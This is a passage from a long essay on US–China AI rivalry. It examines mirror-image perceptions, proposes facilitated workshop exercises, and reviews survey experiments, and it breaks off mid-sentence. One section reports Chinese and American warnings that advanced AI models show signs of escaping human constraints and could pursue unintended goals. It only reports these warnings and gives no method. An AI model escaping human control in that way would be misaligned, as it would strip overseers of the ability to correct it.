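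Their small budgets used to be a good reason to discount these ambitions. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That argument has weakened as cheap Chinese models have improved. Zhou Li notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A company that can get this close to the top with so much less money may not need an American budget to pursue AGI.

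Companies in both countries want AGI, but neither government has fully adopted their goal. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Rendall and colleagues also point to Washington's loosening of its chip controls. Americans who treat Wu's ambition as Beijing's policy make the same mistake as Chinese readers who treat Altman's as Washington's, although Beijing could more easily turn a company's project into a national one.

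The story of a race to superintelligence could become true even if it began as fiction. If American officials tighten the chip controls because they wrongly believe that China has a crash programme, the spiral that Jervis described could lead China to start one. Nobody could then tell from the programme alone whether China would have started it without the tighter controls.

Something like this may already have happened with chips. Edelman wonders whether American restrictions strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing. Xi wanted self-sufficiency anyway, but without the restrictions he might not have found enough support at home for such an expensive effort. Edelman thinks we may never know. An anecdote suggests a similar effect on AI safety. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan. A Chinese participant said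 the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails.

### Different routes, or different means

The two countries differ more clearly in what they do with AI. American companies spend most heavily on the most capable models and the data centres used to train them, while Chinese policy stresses putting AI to use. In Edelman's words, Americans are "looking for benchmarks" while the Chinese are "wiring the factory floor".

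Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, thinks there may be no single winner. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026) divides the competition into several parts, including models, computing power, worldwide influence over standards, and AI in robots and factories. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, but China could still lead in applying AI to machines and in spreading cheap models abroad. Each country could then be ahead in something that frightens the other.

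The American economy also depends more on frontier AI than China's does. CSIS calculates that without investment in information-processing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. An American president therefore has an economic reason to keep data centres growing, whatever he thinks of China. Chinese officials have domestic reasons to promote AI adoption, such as an ageing population.

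The United States and China may have different goals, or they may be pursuing the same goal by different means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If chips are the main constraint, China may be concentrating on adoption because it can't do what American companies do. The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China could help show which explanation is right. If Chinese companies that get more chips put most of them into training frontier models, scarcity was probably holding them back. If they mainly use the chips to run AI for customers, the two countries' goals are more likely to differ.

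### The objection that symmetry excuses an aggressor

Many conservatives during the Cold War thought that comparing the two superpowers in this way was dangerous. In a 1982 Heritage Foundation paper on the "mirror-image fallacy", Charles Baroch argued that Westerners judged the Soviet Union as if it were an ordinary Western state and so overlooked Communist ideology, which he considered the real force behind its behaviour. When Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, the Washington Post's Moscow correspondent wrote that Soviet motives looked like "desperation and self-defense". Baroch replied that Soviet missiles could reach all of Western Europe, which made Russian fears hard to believe.

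His best argument was that an aggressor benefits when its opponents believe in symmetry. He cited a CIA report that Soviet propagandists were promoting the idea that the Soviet Union was America's mirror image, with its own hawks and doves. Americans who accepted this would feel obliged to make concessions to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to help him against supposed hardliners. Similarly, a Chinese official who tells an American visitor that both countries are merely afraid may be sincere, or may be trying to get the chip controls lifted.

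Ideology mattered, but Baroch was too quick to dismiss Soviet fear. In 1981 the KGB had begun a worldwide effort to detect preparations for an American nuclear attack, which suggests that the Soviet government did not feel safe. He also quoted with approval the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who ridiculed the idea of factions in the Politburo. But four years after the paper appeared, Mikhail Gorbachev was leading the Soviet Union and starting reforms that many of his colleagues disliked.

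Bill Drexel of the conservative Hudson Institute makes a present-day version of the objection in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026). He points out that Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Chinese companies use AI for censorship and surveillance, and he worries that selling "smart city" systems to other countries spreads the same methods. On this view, it would be a serious mistake to treat American and Chinese leadership in AI as equally dangerous to other people's freedom.

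Drexel is right about the difference, and evidence of repression is much stronger for China than for the United States. But some of his other evidence makes the two images look more alike. He quotes the former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who wanted to ensure "that we control this global AI agenda" and that American values became the values of the world. Sinema presumably saw this as protection against Chinese values, but a Chinese reader could quote her as proof that the United States seeks dominance. Drexel also says American companies were indispensable in building China's surveillance system.

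### Glaser's test for fear and greed

Deciding between the two views requires a way to tell an insecure state from a greedy one. The American political scientist Charles Glaser, who has spent much of his career on this problem, explains in *Fear Factor* (2024) that the usual answer to a greedy state is to deter it with military strength and a show of resolve. The choice is harder with an insecure state because of the security dilemma.

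In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser proposes asking whether an arms build-up is a state's best way to make itself secure and protect its other vital interests. If it is, the build-up is not evidence of greed. A build-up that goes beyond what the state's situation requires needs another explanation. For AI, an observer would have to judge how much danger each country faces, whether its AI programme is a sensible response, and whether the country also wants things that its safety does not require.

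China has the stronger claim to be in danger, at least in AI, because it has far less computing power and the United States has tried to stop it from buying the best chips. By Glaser's test, then, China's drive to make its own chips is little evidence of greed. The United States has less to fear at the moment, but its fear has some basis. Chan thinks it would be bad for the country if China were first to get a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and could try it on American defences. That danger justifies keeping a lead in cyber security, but it is harder to see why it would justify "unchallenged" dominance in every technology, unless even a small lead in AI will prove decisive.

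Both governments also want more than safety. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which is mainly a wish for markets and influence. China claims Taiwan, which it does not govern, and refuses to rule out taking it by force. Chinese leaders call this defending their own territory, but taking Taiwan would change the status quo against the wishes of most Taiwanese people. China's position on Taiwan is stronger evidence of greed, in Glaser's sense, than anything in its AI plans. Trump also refused, in January 2025, to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland and the Panama Canal.

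A state can also go beyond what safety requires by mistake. Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence might lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the system it builds. If they are right, racing is a poor strategy even for a frightened state. A government that races anyway may have misjudged the risks or listened to companies that profit from the race, so the test can rule out greed more easily than it can establish it.

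### The regime security dilemma

Glaser's test is hardest to apply when a government's safety differs from its country's safety. The Chinese Communist Party defines security very broadly. The Strategist's *The ‘regime security dilemma’ in US–China relations* (2019) points out that the definition in China's National Security Law includes the state's ability to "maintain its ideological domination". An American who funds a workers' rights group in China or promotes an open internet may see this as harmless or even friendly, but it can look like an attack to the Party.

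*The Strategist* calls this a "regime security dilemma". In an ordinary security dilemma, the alarm comes from weapons, which both sides could in principle reduce, but here much of it comes from American principles. In a leaked 2013 communiqué known as Document 9, Party officials described the promotion of "universal values" as an attempt to weaken the theoretical foundations of the Party's leadership. An American government could hardly reassure them without giving up some of its principles. The Party's defences in turn threaten Americans, for example when it tries to silence Chinese students and dissidents who live in the United States.

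The essay's argument fits some American writing on AI well, though the essay does not discuss AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that democracies should use superior AI to secure a lasting advantage, which he hoped might lead to an "eternal 1991". Under his proposal, authoritarian countries could share in the benefits if they moved towards democracy, and would otherwise face a coalition with better AI and stronger armed forces. Many Americans remember 1991 as the peaceful end of the Cold War, but Chinese leaders remember it as the year the Soviet Communist Party lost its state, and they have studied it ever since to avoid the same fate.

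The nearest American equivalent is the fear that people will absorb the Party's values from cheap Chinese models. This is a reasonable worry about censorship, but the American constitution does not depend on keeping out foreign ideas from China, while the Party believes its rule depends partly on keeping out American ones. The Party may therefore be more frightened than any American government without having a better case. Whether it counts as a security seeker depends on whose security matters, because a Chinese leader who resists democratic ideas protects the Party's power, and some Chinese citizens would be freer if he failed.

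### Shared fear of losing control

The two images are most alike in what some people on both sides fear from AI itself. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay with warnings much like those of American safety researchers. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. The essay also warned that military AI leaves commanders less time to decide, so an algorithm's mistake could quickly make a conflict worse.

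According to Thibodeau, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Thibodeau adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. A Chinese government safety framework also includes a warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe.

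The two sides share a fear but still blame each other, and each presents its own leadership as the safer choice. Qing Yuan complained that "individual countries", an obvious reference to the United States, treat AI too much as a security matter, impose export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. In July Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, argued that America's market-led approach paid too little attention to safety and could well send AI out of control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the real threat to AI safety would be to let any country other than the United States set the global standard.

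Some Chinese scholars also suspect the motives behind American warnings. According to a commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American technology companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a similar complaint about American companies and the race with China. The companies may benefit in both cases, but the danger can still be real.

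### The range of opinion in each country

Americans disagree about the race publicly and often fiercely. Amodei wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia calls them "misguided". Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but doubts that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a permanent advantage. Paul Triolo, who wrote about the 2017 plan when it appeared, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that aggressive American policy could lead to conflict and ruin the chance of a global safety framework.

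Chinese experts disagree too, though mostly about technology and policy. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, doubts that bigger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, think a true AGI would need to interact with the physical world. Triolo and others criticise Washington for seeking dominance, but Chinese scholars in China who publicly accuse Beijing of the same are much harder to find. Qi Haotian comes about as close as anyone, having written that both countries want to shift the military balance.

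Counting published opinions can mislead readers about both countries. Americans supply many of the most quotable criticisms of their own government, which can make the United States look like the more aggressive side. Censorship makes Chinese opinion look more uniform than it is, so China can look like a single actor with a single plan.

Public opinion does not form a neat mirror image either. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,605 American adults in March 2025 and found that 77% had an unfavourable view of China, down from 81% a year before. A third called China an enemy, down from 42%. American hostility had eased slightly even though DeepSeek had surprised Americans two months earlier.

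The Chinese public seems much more optimistic about AI itself than the American public. In an online Ipsos poll of about 24,000 adults in 32 countries in April and May 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. Online samples in China tend to be more urban and better educated than the population, and some respondents may avoid criticising a technology their government promotes, but those problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The contrast is also discussed in China. In a conversation translated by Pekingnology (2026), an interviewer for the state-run People's Daily asked the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan why some countries were more pessimistic.

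Neither poll included a question about what people thought the other country wanted AI for. An American can dislike China and still think its AI programme is defensive, and a Chinese person who is enthusiastic about AI may or may not fear the United States.

### Where the images match and where they differ

| Point | Match | Difference | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Both governments want to lead and cite pressure from abroad | Trump demands dominance over rivals; Chinese plans speak of leading and, more recently, of wide adoption | What leaders on each side say in private about AGI |
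| Conduct | Both support their AI industries, develop military AI and want supply chains they control | American companies spend far more on the frontier, and Washington restricts China's chips; China puts more emphasis on adoption and gives away more of its leading models | What Chinese companies would do with plentiful chips |
| Fears of each other | Each fears falling behind and depending on the other | The Party also fears American democratic ideas; Americans fear the spread of Chinese censorship and surveillance | Whether the Party would feel safer if Washington stopped promoting democracy |
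| Fears of AI | Prominent people on both sides warn that AI could escape human control | Each side presents the other's leadership as the greater danger | Whether either government would accept a costly limit on its own AI |
| Expert opinion | Experts in both countries disagree about AGI and how to reach it | Americans can openly accuse their own government of aggression; scholars in China rarely can | What Chinese experts would say without censorship |
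| Public opinion | Unknown, because the polls asked different questions | Chinese respondents are much more optimistic about AI | A survey asking both publics what they think the other country wants AI for |

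## Workshop exercises for making the symmetry visible

In a two-day workshop with a dozen Americans and Chinese who know AI well, a facilitator could find out whether they describe each other's programmes in matching terms when asked the same questions on the same day. Polls and official documents can't show this. The workshop would need good interpreters and some large sheets of paper. The exercises come mainly from labour disputes, psychotherapy and the Cold War, and need some changes to suit AI.

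### Kelman's problem-solving workshop

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, spent more than three decades developing the problem-solving workshop, a small, private meeting where members of rival communities analyse their conflict together rather than negotiate. Most of his participants were politically influential Israelis and Palestinians. Kelman and Cohen explain in *The Problem-Solving Workshop* that the setting, agenda and ground rules are all meant to keep participants analysing the conflict. Nobody may quote a participant outside the room. Participants address each other rather than audiences at home, and they try to explain the conflict without scoring points. Nobody expects them to agree. The two sides have equal standing in the room even if they are unequal outside it, and the facilitators guide the discussion without judging it. Kelman adds in *Conflict Resolution and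 Reconciliation* that people can acknowledge a rival's account as legitimate without fully agreeing with it.

### Image exchange

After a strike at an American chemical company, the psychologist Robert Blake asked the company's president how the strike had turned out. "We won!" the president replied, though the company had lost several contracts. When Blake asked what the real problem had been, the president said he didn't know. The union's president thought his side had lost, and he didn't know what the real problem had been either.

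*From Industrial Warfare to Collaboration* (Blake, 1961) describes 30 experiments in which about 1,000 adults from industry worked in competing groups. When members were sure they understood the rival group's proposal, the researchers tested them on it. Members most often missed the points that both proposals contained, which they recognised as their own but failed to notice in the rival's. Blake had also seen a company's summary of a union's demands that listed 62 differences and left out 162 points of agreement. Someone comparing China's 2017 plan with the American proposal for a Manhattan Project-like programme could easily leave out the points of agreement in the same way.

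With his colleague Jane Mouton, Blake used these findings in real disputes, and Blake and Mouton (1961), in *Reactions to Intergroup Competition Under Win-Lose Conditions*, describe one between a union and a company. For groups that were both willing to take part, Blake recommended an exchange of images:

1. Each group goes to its own room and writes down how it sees itself and how it sees the other group. Later facilitators added a third list, of how the group expects the other to see it.
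2. One representative from each group presents its lists while everyone else stays silent. The representatives may ask what an entry means, but they may not justify or defend anything.
3. The groups separate again to discuss why the other group sees them as it does.
4. The representatives meet once more in front of everyone. They help each other trace where the differences come from, correct misperceptions and consider other explanations for past behaviour.

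The groups end up with six lists on a wall. The third list matters most for AI because, as Jervis argued, people with peaceful intentions tend to assume that others can see those intentions. A group that expected to be described as "a careful competitor" may find that the other group wrote "a bully." It then learns that its intentions are less visible than it assumed, which it would not have learned from an argument about chips.

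The exercise usually goes wrong in the second step. In Blake's experiments, the groups' "clarifying" questions mostly belittled the other side. "Could you clarify why your companies copy our models?", for example, is an accusation. A facilitator can prevent most of this by making every question begin with "Do you mean". Groups can also be too polite, and a list that reads "an important partner with some concerns" is useless. Asking each group to include what its most worried colleague at home would write usually produces a franker list.

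### Role reversal

In 1951 the psychotherapist Carl Rogers suggested that each person in a dispute should have to restate the other's view, to the other's satisfaction, before arguing for their own. Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist and peace researcher at the University of Michigan, developed the idea in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960). He hoped that supporters of liberalism and communism would try it.

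In Rapoport's version, a speaker first restates the opponent's case until the opponent accepts the restatement. The speaker then looks for conditions under which the case would be right. Rapoport thought almost every opinion had some, since even "black is white" is true of a photographic negative. Finally, the speaker looks for the opponent's faults in himself and for his own virtues in the opponent. Later experimenters such as Morton Deutsch and David Johnson concentrated on having people present each other's views, which they called role reversal.

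An AI workshop should use Rapoport's first two steps and drop the last, which he called the assumption of similarity. The participants are trying to find out whether the two countries are similar, and assuming that they are would invite the error of mirror imaging.

An American and a Chinese participant work as a pair and need only a clock and a one-page summary of each document. The American takes five minutes to explain why a sensible official would have supported the 2017 plan. The Chinese participant points out what is missing or wrong, and the American tries again. They then swap, and the Chinese participant does the same for the Manhattan Project proposal. Once both have accepted a statement, each writes down the conditions under which it would be right. The American proposal, for example, makes more sense if the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage and if China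 is close to building it. Two people who disagree about the proposal may find that they disagree mainly about one of those conditions.

Some partners reject any summary of their case that doesn't promote it. The facilitator can limit each person to three attempts and ask the listener "Is that accurate?" instead of "Would you sign it?" Other participants recite the case fluently without taking it seriously, which is harder to detect. Rapoport himself found the rules difficult to keep, according to one critic, whose *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961) describes a "wide discrepancy" between his principles and his treatment of the critic's own article. During the Vietnam War, Rapoport decided his method was mostly irrelevant to opposing a government at war.

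A facilitator could also have the participants swap problems. In *Exchanging Social Positions*, pairs who swapped positions during a task got better at solving a communication problem caused by their different perspectives. The Americans could plan an AI programme for a country that has few advanced chips and may not be able to buy more. The Chinese could advise a legislature that must decide on funding before anyone knows how far its rival has got. The pairs in the experiment were cooperating, however, so rivals may learn less from the swap.

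### Matched passages without country names

This exercise adapts Stuart Oskamp's double-standard experiments. His method needs many people because each sees only one version of the text. With twelve participants, a facilitator can have everyone rate the same passages twice, first without the names and then with them.

These sample passages paraphrase the two documents and leave out anything that names a country.

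| Subject | From China's 2017 plan | From the American commission's report |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from abroad | "Developed countries are building national strategies around AI. We trail them in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips." | "A rival has long sought dominance in new technologies and wants to replace us as the leading power." |
| Goal | "By a set date, our AI should lead the world and our country should be its main centre of AI innovation." | "We should launch a crash programme to build AI that equals or surpasses people at every mental task." |
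| Armed forces | "New technology should reach the armed forces quickly and support command decisions, war-gaming and equipment." | "Suppliers should fill defence orders for AI equipment before ordinary ones." |

Participants privately rate each passage from 1 to 7 on how much it would alarm a neighbouring country. They also guess which country it came from and say how sure they are. They do this at home before the workshop, because Oskamp and Hartry found that hearing both sides made students' opinions more neutral. At the workshop, the facilitator reveals the sources and everyone rates the passages again. A chart then shows how much each rating changed once participants knew the country.

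A person may reasonably rate a passage as more alarming after learning that it came from China's cabinet rather than an advisory commission. The facilitator should therefore ask people why they changed a score before anyone calls the change a double standard.

Specialists will probably recognise the texts, which spoils the first rating. The facilitator can use the guesses to set aside the scores of anyone who identified the source confidently and correctly. Less famous documents are also harder to recognise. But removing every clue changes the passages. Replacing "Manhattan Project" with "crash programme" hides the country better but makes the text less alarming.

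The choice of passages is a more serious weakness, since a facilitator who picks only matching pairs will always find symmetry. Each group should therefore add one passage from the other side that it believes has no counterpart on its own. Americans might choose the State Council's wish to monitor "group cognition and psychological changes" for social stability, and Chinese participants might choose Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. The other group then has ten minutes to look for an equivalent, which it may not find.

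### A joint timeline

Family therapists see a version of the AI spiral in couples. In *Pragmatics of Human Communication* (1967), Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson described a husband who says he withdraws because his wife nags, and a wife who says she nags because he withdraws. The couple agree about what happened but not about who was responding to whom.

For the joint timeline, each group writes the same number of events on cards, and the facilitator pins all of them along a wall in order of date. Every participant then marks each card as a response, an initiative or both. Anyone who marks a response must draw a line back to the event that prompted it, or write "domestic" if the reason lay at home. The finished wall might look something like this, with invented marks:

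| Event | Most Americans | Most Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017: China's State Council issues its AI plan | Initiative | Response to American plans of 2016 |
| October 2022: Washington restricts chip sales | Response to China's military use of AI | Initiative |
| November 2024: The American commission proposes a Manhattan Project-like programme | Response to China's progress | Initiative |
| 2025: Beijing restricts rare earth exports | Initiative | Response to American trade restrictions |
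| December 2025: Washington launches Pax Silica | Response to the rare earth restrictions | Initiative |

The timeline's advantage over the other exercises is that dates can prove a participant wrong. Chinese participants who trace the 2017 plan to the White House's research plan of October 2016 would have to explain why Chinese scientists had already proposed a national programme that July. Participants can see this problem without relying on the facilitator's opinion. Blake thought that when two groups establish facts together, it does much to reduce the bias of seeing a dispute from one side.

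Groups often get stuck on where to begin. Americans may want to start with Chinese industrial policy and Chinese participants with an earlier American embargo, and either side can always cite a still earlier event. The facilitator can leave space at both ends of the wall and let each group add cards without the other's consent. Kelman did not think even reconciliation required an agreed history, although each side would have to admit some of the other's truth into its own account.

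Marking an action as a "response" also doesn't show that the action was justified. A government can respond to a real provocation with far more than safety requires, or use the provocation as an excuse. The facilitator can ask each group to pick one of its own government's responses and describe a smaller alternative.

### A shared glossary

Some disagreements are partly about words. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American who proposes talks on AI safety may seem to be proposing talks on national security. *Tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, causes similar confusion. Participants could also work on the terms "dominance", *zhuyao*, "race", "containment" and "military-civil fusion".

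Each mixed pair takes two terms and fills in a card with what speakers on each side usually mean, what listeners on the other side tend to hear, and a sentence from a real document. The pair then suggests a plainer phrase to use during the workshop, such as "preventing accidents" for one sense of *anquan*. Participants can start from the glossary that experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University compiled in their own AI dialogue.

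The work can turn into a negotiation, with each side defending its government's preferred wording. Two definitions side by side are more useful than one vague compromise. Participants may also come to believe that clearer wording will settle every disagreement, but a Chinese reader who fully understands "unchallenged dominance" will still dislike it.

### An illustration: two days with twelve people

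This agenda is an invented example. The American and Chinese sides each have two former officials, two AI researchers and two scholars. Two facilitators from other countries run the meeting, and four interpreters work in pairs.

This workshop lasts only two days. Kaufman's *Toward Innovative Solutions* describes a longer one, in which participants spent days learning to solve problems together and turned to their own conflicts only in the last two days. To make up for the shorter time, the facilitators meet each group online beforehand to explain the rules and collect the first ratings of the passages. A friendly dinner would not replace this preparation, because Blake reported that work and play in neutral company did little to reduce friction between groups.

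| Time | Day one | Day two |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Ground rules and introductions | Role reversal in mixed pairs |
| 10:00 | Sources of the passages revealed; second ratings | Role reversal continued; conditions written down |
| 11:30 | Groups write their three lists in separate rooms | Joint timeline |
| 13:00 | Lunch | Lunch |
| 14:00 | Representatives present the lists | Shared glossary |
| 15:00 | Groups discuss the lists separately | Evidence that would change an entry |
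| 16:00 | Representatives explore the differences | What participants can say and do at home |
| 17:30 | Close | Close |

The passages come first because people rate them alone and have nothing to defend yet. Role reversal comes on the second day, after each person has heard the other group's complaints. Kaufman also reserved the final phase for when participants return home to colleagues who have not shared the experience and may be suspicious of it.

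By the end of the first morning, the lists might include entries like these:

| List | American group | Chinese group |
|---|---|---|
| How we see ourselves | "We need a lead because an authoritarian government would misuse one." | "We started late and want technology that nobody can cut off." |
| How we see them | "They want to displace us and use civilian companies to arm themselves." | "They want to keep us behind and call it national security." |
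| How we expect them to see us | "Arrogant, but basically law-abiding." | "Copycats who are catching up too fast." |

The first two rows match fairly closely, with each group describing itself as careful and the other as ambitious. The third row doesn't. The Americans expected a complaint about their manners and got one about their aims, while the Chinese expected contempt and found fear. The facilitator might ask:

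- What has your government done that could have led a reasonable person to write that entry?
- Which entry about the other country would you keep even if everything it says about its motives were true?
- When your government published this document, how did you expect the other one to react?
- What would a frightened government in their position have done differently?

During role reversal on the second day, an American might first say that China wrote the 2017 plan because it felt humiliated. His partner would probably object that he had left out the ageing population, the need for growth and the shortage of top researchers. His second attempt would be duller and more accurate. She might then speak for the American commission and say that its members wanted to stay rich. He could reply that they also feared what an authoritarian government would do with AGI and thought it dangerous to wait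 for proof.

She may not be free to repeat the first part of that. A phrase such as "a supporter of this proposal believes that" lets her state the fear without endorsing it.

### Participants who can't speak freely

In Blake's experiments, representatives who met to decide which group had the better proposal usually deadlocked. They knew that their group would treat them as heroes if they won and as traitors if they gave way. A Chinese scholar at an institute that advises the government has stronger reasons to be careful, and so does an American from an AI company that has told Congress it needs help against China.

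Blake advised groups to bring several possible solutions instead of a fixed position, and the same idea works for explanations. Each group can offer three reasons why its government adopted its plan, ranging from the most to the least flattering, and nobody has to endorse any of them. The official explanation can be posted as one of the three. Written cards also help, although they offer little anonymity when only six people could have written one in Chinese.

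The facilitator should admit at the start that confidentiality has limits. Some participants may have to report the meeting to an employer or a government, and a ground rule cannot release them from that duty. Participants should know this about one another before anyone speaks, so that each can decide what to risk saying.

Chinese participants who criticise Beijing may risk their careers or worse. If the Americans write five criticisms of their own government and the Chinese write none of theirs, the facilitator should treat the blank Chinese list as missing information and not compare the number of criticisms.

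Some questions are easier for both groups to answer. For example, "What would a stranger find alarming in your country's plan?" lets a Chinese participant describe a concern as someone else's misunderstanding. He may think the concern is valid, but nobody should press him to say so.

### Translation

Consecutive interpreting, in which the interpreter speaks after each speaker, leaves about thirty minutes of discussion in an hour's session. Working in English would save time, but it would favour the Americans and the Chinese participants who have studied abroad, who may be the least typical of their colleagues.

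Each group should write its lists in its own language. One interpreter translates each entry, and a second translates it back without seeing the original. If "keep us behind" comes back as "hold us down", the group can choose which it meant before the sheet goes on the wall. The matched passages need the same check in both directions. Their translators should also use a neutral style, since Chinese participants will recognise the rhythm of a State Council document even with its nouns removed.

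### The charge of false equivalence

An American who has worked on Xinjiang might object to the whole idea, because two columns on a wall put a government that persecutes a minority beside one that its citizens can vote out, and anyone who sees them will think they are being presented as equals. A Chinese participant could object just as strongly that the columns put a country that has the chips beside one it has tried to deprive of them. Charles Baroch's Cold War warning that belief in symmetry helps an aggressor applies here too.

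This objection is partly right. The wall needs a separate sheet for things with no match, and the facilitators should refuse to issue a joint statement, because either government could quote it as an admission.

People in a dispute may not distort each other's views equally either. *Defending or Challenging the Status Quo* reports a study of 311 people in which those who challenged an existing arrangement dismissed the defenders' position more than the defenders dismissed theirs. The challengers were more inclined to see the other position as irrational and as the product of outside influences. The study was not about rival states, and the United States and China each defend some arrangements and challenge others. Still, the finding is a good reason to measure both groups rather than assume their errors cancel out.

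### How to show a match without giving a verdict

Blake's experiments show why the facilitator should avoid ruling on who is right. Both groups called an impartial judge fair and unbiased before he decided which of them had the better proposal. Afterwards, the losers still thought he was intelligent and basically honest, but now found him unfair, thoughtless and tactless. If a facilitator announced on the first afternoon that China was the more frightened country, six participants would be hostile on the second day.

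Even a false image of a rival is worth examining. Fisher (2008), writing about this kind of workshop, starts from the view that perceptions help determine how people behave towards the other party. A mistaken Chinese belief about American aims can still lead Beijing to buy chips or build weapons.

The participants can demonstrate the match themselves by drawing lines between entries that correspond. Private ratings make it more precise. Each person scores both countries' AI programmes from 1, "a bid for dominance", to 7, "purely defensive", and guesses the average score that the other group will give to his or her own country. These averages are invented:

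| Rating | American group | Chinese group |
|---|---|---|
| Our own programme | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| The other country's programme | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Our guess at how they rate our programme | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Each group rated its own country above the other, by 3.2 points for the Americans and 3.8 for the Chinese. Both also overestimated how harmless they look to the other group. The Americans expected a rating of 4.0 from the Chinese and received 2.3, and the Chinese expected 3.9 from the Americans and received 2.6. The facilitator can read out these numbers without taking a side, because matching images are consistent with either government being frightened or greedy. The averages come from only twelve people, so they don't describe the two countries, and one participant switching from 7 to 1 would move a group's average by a full point.

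A facilitator can stay neutral about motives and still correct factual errors. If someone claims that China planned to overtake the United States by 2025, the facilitator can hand out the State Council's text and ask where that goal appears. The facilitator can also correct a participant who infers from a commission's recommendation that the American government adopted the Manhattan Project proposal.

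In the second afternoon's session on evidence, each group chooses an entry about the other country and writes down what evidence would persuade it to cross the entry out. An American might cross out "they want to displace us" if China accepted rules in its new Shanghai organisation that held back its own AI companies. A Chinese participant might cross out "they want to keep us behind" if Washington went on selling advanced chips after Chinese models had caught up. If nobody can name such evidence, the entry stays on the wall with a note beside it, so the other group knows that no concession is likely to remove it.

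## Experiments on whether seeing the other side's view reduces hostility

Image exchange and role reversal are based on the idea that people become less hostile when they understand a rival's view of a conflict. Political scientists have tested this idea on Americans and Chinese with shorter exercises, mostly perspective taking, in which participants imagine how a situation looks to someone else. The effects were usually small, and in one experiment perspective taking made Chinese participants more willing to escalate. None of these experiments was about AI.

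### Parallel surveys in China and the United States

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek surveyed the American and Chinese publics in 2016 and published the results in *World Politics* in 2024. *Perceiving a Competitor*, Abbe's 2026 review for the US Army War College, describes two conflict scenarios from the surveys, one set in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii. In both countries, respondents thought their own side acted from defensive motives and the other side from offensive ones. Because the surveys matched, this is better evidence of mirror-image perception than Bronfenbrenner's conversations. However, Chinese respondents thought much worse of American intentions than Americans did of Chinese ones.

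The researchers also asked some respondents to consider the other side's perceptions before answering. Americans who did this became more willing to de-escalate in response to a Chinese de-escalation, but Chinese respondents became more inclined to escalate after the United States de-escalated.

Abbe gives two explanations for the Chinese result. One is that Chinese respondents took de-escalation as a sign of weakness. The other is that perspective taking strengthened their existing tendency to see American actions as signals of resolve rather than trust. Pushing harder because a rival looks weak is how a greedy state thinks, but people who push harder because the rival looks determined may be acting out of fear. Abbe doesn't settle which motive was stronger.

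In the published abstract, on the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Kai QUEK* page, Kertzer and his co-authors conclude that scholars have overstated the benefits of perspective taking, which can backfire when people perceive threats to their identities and goals. Backfiring makes sense if people already believe the rival is hostile. A Chinese respondent who thinks Washington wants to keep China down may only imagine that plan in more detail when trying to think like an American official. An earlier abstract on Kertzer's website contains the broader claim that perspective taking "can often lead to escalation rather than cooperation". The published wording fits the results better, since the Americans became more cooperative.

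*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint, reports instead that perspective taking reduced preferences for escalation. It uses replication data from surveys and experiments in China and the United States, probably the same data as the earlier study. Both findings could be right if the effects in the two countries had opposite signs, because their average could then be positive or negative, depending on how the analyst combined them. A reduction among Chinese respondents alone, however, would contradict the earlier finding. The preprint also reports that nationalism consistently predicted support for escalation, especially among people who thought the other side was hostile.

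Americans may also have changed since 2016. Abbe notes that 71% still viewed China unfavourably in spring 2026, even after opinion had warmed slightly over two years, and she suspects that Americans might now respond more as the Chinese did.

### Telling people that the fear is mutual

The closest test of making the symmetry visible comes from Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, who ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars expect to calm a security dilemma:

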